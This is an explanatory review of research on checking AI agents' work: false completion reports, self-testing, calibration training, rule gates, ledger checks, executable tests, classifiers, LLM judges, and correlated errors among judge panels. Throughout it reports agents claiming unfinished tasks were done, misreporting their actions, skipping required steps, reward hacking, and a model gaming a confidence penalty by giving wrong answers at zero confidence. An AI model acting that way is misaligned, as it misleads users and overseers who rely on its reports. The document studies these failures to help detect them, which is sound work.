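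Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished. Or training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between reporting work and doing it. The study tests neither explanation. OpenAI attributed similar false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. Yet the GPT-5.6 models, released later, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

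These rates apply to long, tedious reviews and would be a poor guide to short tasks. The researchers designed the collections to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected the comparison between models.

### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written for developers during ordinary work against the trajectories that preceded them. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. These claims include mistaken explanations and conclusions that go beyond the evidence as well as overclaiming, so the 37% is not comparable with the OverclaimBench figures.

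Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the user did not have the change they were waiting for. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it still hung when the user tried again.

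In a separate collection of 339 claims, a user had challenged each claim and the agent had admitted the problem. About 69% of the claims overstated success. For instance, an agent said all the changes were in place when one screen still had the old controls. Another 13% misreported what the agent had done or observed, such as the number of files or the result of a check. The collection excludes mistakes that no user noticed or that the agent never admitted.

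Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under 6 minutes. These averages include repairing the work as well as correcting the report, so they don't measure the effort caused by the false statement alone.

Comparing reports with trajectories can be automated fairly well. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. Its detection rate was 87% and its false-alarm rate was about 2%. When the same model was given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the rates were 60% and 4%. In one false alarm, the detector flagged an agent's statement that an installation had created a file. The installation normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it existed. The researchers labeled the test data themselves,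 and all the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs.

Even an accurate reading of the trajectory may not show whether the task succeeded. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites, sometimes by adding fake "Saved" messages. On those websites, 54% to 85% of the runs that browser agents declared finished had failed.

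Many harnesses use such declarations to decide when to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked customer-service agents in a simulated telecoms company to end each message with a tag naming the stage of the task, then compared the tags with the state of the simulation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the stage correctly in at least 87% of messages before they had changed anything and after the task was complete. In between, they were right in only 6% to 12% and usually named a stage they had already passed.

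Some newer models made the opposite mistake and reported finished tasks as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra reported its status correctly in every message during the work, once the researchers had removed a formatting error, but in only 48% of messages after completion. A harness that waited for its completion tag would often have kept running unnecessarily. The wording may explain part of this, because the benchmark counted some tasks as complete when the agent handed the customer to a person, even though the customer's problem could reasonably be considered unsolved at that point.

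### Agents that test their own work

Running a test should be more reliable than stating a probability, because the result comes from a computer rather than the agent's impression. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more reliable it is. The researchers ran ten models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. In every run, LLM judges located the point where the agent first had a complete solution and recorded the result of the agent's next check. The researchers then replayed the run to that point and graded the solution with the benchmark's official tests.

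Agents almost always checked their work. They did so in 99.5% of the runs that produced a complete solution, although the instructions did not ask for it. When a check revealed an error, there really was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents went on to repair only 49.4% of the errors they had detected. Of the solutions that passed, 51.5% were correct. Applying the average rates to 100 first solutions gives roughly this picture:

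| First solution | Check finds an error | Check finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| 68 wrong | 42 | 26 |
| 32 correct | 3 | 29 |

A pass means so little here partly because two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. The figures also describe the first check on the first complete solution, not the final submission. Later checks caught some of the errors the first one missed.

There is still a strong case for self-checking. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% for final ones, and every model improved by at least 14.6 points. In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. Its first version looked finished, but the proof checker rejected one line. The agent worked out that it had applied a rule in the wrong direction and corrected the mistake, and the proof passed.

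The 25-point gain covers everything the agents did after their first complete solution, and there was no comparison group of agents that could not run checks. An agent that expects to test its work may also produce a rougher first version, so the gain may overstate the benefit of checking. Even so, it would probably be a mistake for a company to switch off self-testing because it misses errors.

Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 was right first time in 49% of runs and caught half of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right first time in 12% and caught 70%. The errors GPT-5.5 still made may have been harder to spot. However, GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors it caught, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

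A sound test can still miss an error because the agent chooses what to test. The proof checker independently checked the whole task. Many other checks cover less, such as whether a file exists or a program runs on one input. If the second agent at the shop misreads the policy and then writes a script to recompute the refund, the script will contain the same misreading and the figures will match.

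Training is one way to make agents better at checking their work. Luo and colleagues let a small model work until it had a complete solution, then had a stronger model take over, test the solution and repair it. They trained the small model only on the stronger model's part. Across three Qwen models, this raised success on one coding benchmark by 10 to 17 points. Training on the stronger model's entire runs instead raised success by only 1 to 9 points and lowered scores on another coding benchmark by 6 to 26 points. The first method probably works better because the small model practices on the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

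These results come from one benchmark and one harness, and LLM judges decided where each first solution appeared. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the judges labeled whether there was a solution, whether the agent checked it and what the check found. All three labels were correct 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the judge.

### Training agents to state better confidence

Developers can also train a model to report confidence that matches its results. The usual method gives the model a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated confidence c and the outcome. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is

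p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent's stated confidence c affects only the second term on the right, which is smallest when c equals p. The agent therefore does best by stating the true probability.

That holds for a fixed set of answers, but a model in training can also change its answers. Xuan and colleagues gave search agents one point for a correct answer, minus the squared-error penalty. Under this rule, any answer given with 0% confidence scores zero, whether it is right or wrong. A model that is bad at judging its own answers can therefore safely give wrong answers and report no confidence in them. In their smallest model, the ECE on a set of factual questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

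They then changed the rule so that every correct answer scored at least one point and no wrong answer scored more than zero. The same model reached 45.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.30. On a set of unfamiliar questions, its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and its accuracy rose slightly. Its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, so the training had improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just lowered its confidence. The models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks had short answers that were clearly right or wrong.

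On a longer task, a confidence estimate needs to predict whether the whole run will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state, at every step, its confidence that the run would succeed. The training data came from two text-based game environments and a simulated online shop. Training raised the model's AUROC from close to chance in all three (0.46 to 0.58) to between 0.68 and 0.85. After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were over four times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful run.

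Part of that improvement comes from the step number and the length of the agent's output. A formula that used only these two factors did better than the trained model in both games. When Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model's AUROC fell to between 0.63 and 0.81, still above the untrained model's score.

In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts at household tasks in one of the games. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, its success rate did not fall, and the AUROC of its confidence in the first few steps rose by between 0.05 and 0.10. Comparing repeated attempts at each task showed that the agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If that carries over to larger models, trained confidence could help the shop decide at the outset which complaints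 to send to a person, but it would be less help in noticing when the agents had mishandled a complaint they usually get right.

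## How the checks work

Even after training, an agent's confidence is still its own assessment of its work. Other verifiers use evidence from other sources. A rule checks a proposed action against the records it would change, and querying the database again afterward shows what did change. An executable test runs the finished work. Classifiers and LLM judges read the trajectory, and a verifying agent collects its own evidence.

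### Rules that block an action

A gate is a rule that runs after the agent chooses a tool call and before the tool carries it out. Common agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain, have a place to attach one. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) points out that the harness holds the call until the rule returns a decision, so the rule still applies when a message has led the model to choose a bad call.

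*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns either "allow" or "reject" with a reason. At the shop, a gate that compared the name on the order with the name on the complaint would reject the $240 refund on the misread order number. The agent would receive the reason and could then look for the right order.

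Researchers tested four gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. The gates raised that model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that experiment.

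Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, none of which were part of the correct solution. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without it, because the gate checked the booking record rather than the customer's claims. But a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were needed for the correct solution.

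A gate also cannot complete a task for the agent. In one task, the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts. Gates added no benefit in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden requests.

A language model can help write the rules, but its rules need checking too. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to translate written policies into gates. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. An ordinary program compared the draft rules with the tools' definitions and repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults of this kind.

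The rules that remained cut policy violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's state-changing calls in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. In a simulated bank, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or dealt with before. It stopped every transfer to an attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only on the bill.

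Gates work best for questions that stored data can settle. The shop's gate can compare two names, but the order database doesn't show whether the lamp arrived broken.

### Reading the records afterwards

After the payment tool replies, the harness can query the payment ledger itself. It compares the result with a postcondition, a statement of what should now be true. For the lamp, the ledger should contain exactly one refund of $60 to this customer for order 4417.

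The tool's reply is a poor substitute for checking the effect, because the two may not match. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways this happens. A request can time out after the payment has gone through. A database can take a while to show a change. An action with several parts can stop halfway, and another process can alter the record first.

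The verifier can return true, false or unknown. If the payment call times out, the harness waits and then reads the ledger. If the refund is there, the harness stops, and if the refund is missing, it tries the call again. If the state is unclear, it waits and rereads the ledger. Every attempt carries the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

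In a simulator with frequent faults, agents that retried without checking produced duplicates in 72% of runs when the task was to send one welcome message. With the verifier, duplicates fell to 20% of runs and task success rose from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for agents that checked and retried if necessary. The gap is small for so few runs, but the tools can fail again during a retry.

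A reading catches only the errors that its postcondition tests for. If the verifier checks only that a refund exists, a $6 refund will pass even when the amount is wrong. The procedure published by Mansoor and colleagues also uses the verifier only when the tool's reply is ambiguous, so it would accept a clear "success" that was wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) describes services that return a success code with an empty result, which an agent may take for progress. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes checking every tool result, and finds that 61 of 84 documented operations in 13 public services allow an exact check.

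The shop should also look for changes that nobody asked for. A query about the $60 refund would pass even if the agent had also closed the customer's account. The method in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) compares all observed changes with the approved ones, so it detects the extra action even though the agent achieved the requested goal.

### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program on the agent's work and returns pass or fail. If an agent rewrites the shop's refund calculator, a test can feed it sample orders and compare each result with the correct refund. A test can also replay a whole complaint on a copy of the database and compare the final state with the expected one.

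Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that checks catch more errors when they put the work into a different form. For example, running code or looking at a screenshot of the page it produces should catch more errors than rereading the code. This is an engineer's argument, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier finding that reviewers who read plausible code tend to believe it is correct.

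A test covers only what its author thought of. If the agent breaks refunds in euros but every sample order is in dollars, the tests still pass. Tests can also reject valid work, and *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this is the bigger problem when models write the tests.

VerifierBench contains 222 tasks drawn from six existing benchmarks. A model receives the instructions and environment for a task and writes a verifier, a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then run the verifier on hidden cases, 4,993 across all tasks. The 1,566 valid cases include alternative ways of doing each task, and the 3,427 invalid ones include attempts to fool the verifier.

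Across 19 models, the programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid work but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid work. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, rejected 95% and accepted 67%. The averages over all 19 models varied with the kind of work:

| What the program had to check | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (95 tasks) | 79% | 86% |
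| The resulting state (80 tasks) | 28% | 85% |
| Code changes (47 tasks) | 40% | 91% |

Some programs crashed or gave no verdict, but for every model explicit rejections made up most of the shortfall in accepted work.

The high rejection rates are less impressive than they look, because many of these programs rejected every case in their task. Across the nine models with detailed records, those programs accounted for 88% to 96% of the valid solutions wrongly rejected.

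The mistakes were often small. In one retail task, a program had to recognise an order with three office items. Its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a banking task, a program's list of the tools an agent could use omitted a permitted query that only read the customer's past disputes, so it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

The models tested their programs, but often with solutions that shared the same assumption. In other cases, they submitted a program without seeing it accept a complete valid solution. Asking GPT-6 Astra for more reasoning effort barely changed its overall score. The researchers suggest confirming that a new test accepts one correct solution, then trying other solutions that the task permits, although they have not measured how much this helps. At the shop, that would mean trying the test on a refund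 to a card and then, if the policy allows it, on a refund as store credit.

Published benchmarks also contain faulty tests. The researchers started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 for confirmed defects in the original tests or answer keys. In 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Small trained classifiers

If the shop has no suitable test and cannot query the outcome, for example because another company holds the record, it can still use the transcript. It can train a small classifier on past runs with known outcomes to learn which words or tool calls tend to accompany failure. The classifier takes a new transcript as a table of weighted word counts and estimates the probability that the agent's claim of success is false.

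*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this approach on false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the ground truth shows that it has not. The main data are 9,876 customer-service trajectories from τ²-bench, produced by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these trajectories, 1,730 failed. False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecoms.

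In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could also see the state of the system, whereas in the other two domains only the agent had access. Having a second party who can check the system may discourage false claims, or at least expose them before the conversation ends. But telecoms was the only domain of this kind and had just 15 false successes, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the gap. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the request should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

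Advani measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier gives a false success a more suspicious score than a real one. The classifier scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. If the shop used the classifier to flag the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it would catch 72% of the false successes, and half the flags would be false alarms.

The classifier performs worse outside the domain it was trained on. It scored below 0.7 when trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simpler version's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83.

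The classifier might also have simply learned the labelling rule, because Advani labelled a failed run as a false success if its closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been". Two checks suggest that it learned more than this. Removing the 30 most informative terms hardly changed the score, and a version that wasn't given the closing message did almost as well as one that was. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

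The shop could use a classifier trained on last quarter's refunds to select which messages promising a refund a person should check. The classifier runs in about a millisecond, so the shop could use it on every conversation. But it can't verify that a particular refund exists, so the shop should query the ledger instead where it can.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge also reads the transcript, usually with instructions and sometimes with the relevant policy, and returns a verdict with reasons. It needs no training examples and can assess things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the shop's message to the customer was clear. But without tools, it can judge only what it is given.

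Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from 2024 or 2025, as judges on a sample of the τ²-bench runs. The prompt variants included one with a checklist, one that told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn, and one that left out the agent's closing message. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, but none of them scored above 0.64.

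The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not do the task. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge would have scored them the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three judges examined scored the false successes 0.27 to 0.36 higher for task completion. An agent that writes "your refund has been processed" is more likely to get past such a judge than one that admits the refund failed. The classifier had learned from actual outcomes, so it could treat the same phrases as a sign of possible failure.

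One of the paper's comparisons overstates the gap between the classifier and the best judge. At a flag rate of 10%, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. Judging from the reported figures, though, false successes were about 7% of the cases in the classifier's test and nearly half of those in the judge's, so a judge that flagged 10% of cases could catch at most about a fifth of the false successes. The judge still did poorly, since only 58% of its flags were correct and random flagging would have been correct almost half the time. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on the proportion of false successes in the test.

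A second part of the study uses AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, with agents built on much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a status. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 here, and the classifier had 0.95. These scores are weak evidence of how well either would work for monitoring, because every run in the test had failed. A perfect judge would have called them all incomplete and scored 0.5, and the classifier was predicting what the agent's recorded status already showed.

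Judges can do much better in other settings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. A judge chosen for its results on five benchmarks correctly judged about 90% of the runs in a sixth. These judges had screenshots, which come from the phone and not from the agent's own report. They misjudged some completed tasks that left nothing visible on the screen, such as deleting an item from a database.

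A judge's input can matter more than the model used as the judge. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, as would happen if the shop's second agent skipped a required lookup but the customer still got the same message. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. Its input was identical for each faulty run and the correct run it came from, so it must have flagged both at the same rate, and these figures don't show that it could detect the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs.

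The planted faults were probably easier to spot than the natural failures in Advani's data, where judging turn by turn did not help. The experiment still shows why anyone testing a judge should measure its false-alarm rate on matching correct runs. A company could also use several judges, but this helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

### Agents that collect their own evidence

A verifying agent can open files, run programs and query services, so it need not rely on the transcript. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that divides this work among six LLM roles. An ordinary program coordinates them and computes the verdict, and none of the roles can award a pass. Applied to the lamp, it would work like this:

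1. **Capture the evidence.** The system stores the task, the log of tool calls, the agent's final answer and the state that the agent left behind.
2. **Extract the claims.** An extractor lists what the agent claims and which claims depend on which, for example that order 4417 was a $60 lamp and that the customer has received $60. It does this before any check runs, so the results cannot influence the list. Each claim about a past event points to an entry in the log.
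3. **Set the requirements.** A compiler works out what would count as success from the task and basic information about the starting state. It does not see the agent's answer or log, so the agent cannot narrow the goal. A critic then looks for a case in which every requirement holds but the refund is still wrong, or the refund is right but a requirement fails.
4. **Run the checks.** One role proposes a method for each requirement, such as a ledger query. A second runs it and saves the output, and a third reviews whether the result answers the question. Someone who doubts the result can replay the check.
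5. **Compute the verdict.** The final claim is verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. It cannot pass on the log alone, since some of the evidence must come from the state left behind. If a check crashes, it counts as no evidence.

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among finished attempts at 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs per task. In 53 of the tasks, all five runs had passed or all five had failed, so the choice mattered in only 36. The system ranked a passing run first in 30 of those 36. An LLM judge that scored transcripts with the same model succeeded in 24, and the best published version of that judge, which uses a different model, succeeded in about 28. The scoring may have helped the new system a little, because a task counted as a success even if a passing run only tied for first, and broad verdicts produce more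 ties than fine-grained scores.

They also attached the system to a working agent, which received any refuted claim and the counterexample while it could still fix the problem:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

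Sun and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and runs with the verifier took about ten times as long. They did not give the plain agent the same extra computation, so some of the improvement may come from that computation rather than from better checking.

In one case, active checking found a fault that a benchmark's tests had missed. The task asked for a fast routine to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. A submitted program passed the tests, which checked correctness on a single random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a valid matrix for which the program's answer broke the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call the submission reward hacking, although the fault looks like an ordinary rounding error. The agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and left the code unchanged.

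The system chose wrongly on six tasks, two for each of three reasons. In the first pair, it verified bad work because its evidence came from things the agent had produced. At the shop, this would be like checking the refund against the amount that the second agent had written in the case record. In the second pair, it read a requirement too literally and refuted the only run that had passed. In the third, it couldn't run the software that the check needed. When Sun and colleagues rejudged some runs with a different model, that model corrected several errors but still approved a database recovery based on the database that the agent had repaired.

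### What outcome checks miss

Checking the outcome can't catch an error in the specification, such as the refund policy that left out the $8 delivery charge. A gate, a ledger query, a test and a verifying agent would all accept a $60 refund, because each would use that policy to determine the correct amount. To find the error, someone has to compare the policy with what the shop intended, or notice that customers keep writing back about delivery charges.

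A correct outcome can also hide forbidden steps. If the agents refund the right amount without confirming who the customer is, the ledger looks the same as if they had checked. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this corrupt success. According to Advani, the paper found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successful. LLM judges did part of that assessment, so the range includes any errors they made.

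The retry experiment contains a similar case. On a task that involved recording an invoice, agents that retried without checking reached the correct final state in 96% of runs at the highest fault level, but they also wrote something twice in 76% of runs. A report that gave only the success rate would have hidden these duplicate writes.

Catching such problems requires a process check, which compares the trajectory with the steps that the policy requires or forbids. Code can check some steps, such as whether an identity check came before the payment. Other steps take place in the conversation. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), which describes a voice agent, uses separate checks for whether the agent read the details back and got explicit confirmation before changing a record, because the database cannot show this. For agents that operate a computer, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses an LLM judge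 to label every step with the subgoal it serves and whether it makes progress.

Process checks can reject valid solutions over harmless steps, as the banking program in VerifierBench did nine times because of an extra query. A process check should therefore cover only the steps that the policy requires or forbids, and leave the agent free to choose the rest of its route. It also needs a complete log, which the harness should write, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave out the step that broke the rules.

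## How independent one checker is of another

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. In the earlier refund example, a verifier caught 30 of 40 wrong refunds and missed 10. Suppose the shop adds another verifier that also catches 75% of wrong refunds. If the two verifiers' misses are unrelated, the second should catch 7 or 8 of the remaining 10. If the second misses the same refunds as the first, all 10 still get through.

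Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. The correlation φ (phi) is 0 if they miss the same cases no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. If each misses a share q of the wrong refunds, the share that gets past both is

q² + φq(1 − q)

With q = 0.25 and φ = 0.39, about 13.6% get past both checkers, or 5 of the 40. That is about twice as many as with unrelated checkers. The shop would be unlikely to notice, because two checkers that make the same mistake agree.

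### Four kinds of separation

Suppose the second agent worked out a refund from last year's returns policy. A reviewer can be separate from that agent in four ways, and each leaves room for a shared mistake:

| Separation | At the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The same model reviews the refund in a new conversation, without the agent's reasoning | It misreads the policy as the agent did |
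| Earlier verdicts | The reviewer does not know whether another verifier approved the refund | It makes the same mistake unprompted |
| Model | Another company's model reviews the same case file | It relies on the same old policy |
| Evidence | The reviewer fetches the current policy and the order record itself | It misreads them |

Organisational independence is a separate matter, since an outside firm could run the same model on the same case file.

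A model that checks its own work in a new conversation no longer sees the reasoning that led to a mistake, but it still has the same tendencies. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models review wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each review took place in a new conversation, and the reviewer was not told which model had written the answer. All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how plausible each model's errors were.

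Hiding the models' wrong answers from them did not solve the problem. When they worked on the same questions again, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Medical images are a hard case, and the models accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images.

Seeing an earlier verdict can also sway a reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts included a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included a prior score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

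In a second test, on a company's classification data, a wrong earlier label flipped about 10% of correct judgments to that label and blocked 48% of error corrections. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect on scores. It is safer for the harness to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

### Counting effective votes

With more than two judges, the average correlation of their errors determines how many independent votes the panel is worth. Record each judge's error as 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right, and suppose every judge's errors have the same variance σ². The average of n independent judges then has variance σ²/n. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance of the average is

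[kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The first term in the square brackets adds up the judges' own variances, and the second adds what each pair shares. Setting the result equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than about 2.6 votes:

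| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.1 | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 |

The formula shows how much averaging steadies the result, not how accurate the panel is. A panel equivalent to two independent votes can still do worse than its best member if weaker judges outvote that member.

### Nine judges from seven families

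The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

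Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the pair with the highest correlation was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, slightly fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

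Kohli estimates that ten human labels, drawn at random for each item, amount to 5.79 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. The comparison with the models favours the humans because the answer key is the majority view of the same annotators. A majority of them can therefore never share a wrong answer, whereas the nine models did on 51 items.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But this does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. In a different test, where the judges picked the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and the best single judge beat it by 95.5% to 92.7%.

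A bigger limitation is that newer models have since replaced most of these judges, and none of the judges had tools or an agent's trajectory to examine. Therefore, 0.391 is a poor guide to any particular checking layer, although the formula still applies.

### Errors that models share

Larger studies had already found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably match more than a third of the time.

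One study found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An LLM judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. In the study, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Models from 2026 show the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three recent LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the shared errors may again be defensible readings.

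Two models from different companies can be more alike in their errors than two from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had models judge 300 factual claims from the same evidence. They measured how much the models' errors overlapped on a scale where 0 means errors coincide only as often as the models' accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always coincide. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 with Google's similarly sized Gemma, but only 0.52 with a smaller Qwen model.

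The two larger models tended to decline when the evidence was incomplete. One claim named two men who were jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the jail sentence without naming them. The small Qwen model accepted the claim, while both larger models answered that there was not enough information.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which some models proposed findings and another audited them. On claims that the larger Qwen model had misjudged on its own, the procedure reached the wrong verdict in 24 of 52 cases when that model was the auditor and in 32 of 59 when Gemma was. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the outside auditor was more independent. All the models ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, which may have affected their errors.

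### When a second model helped

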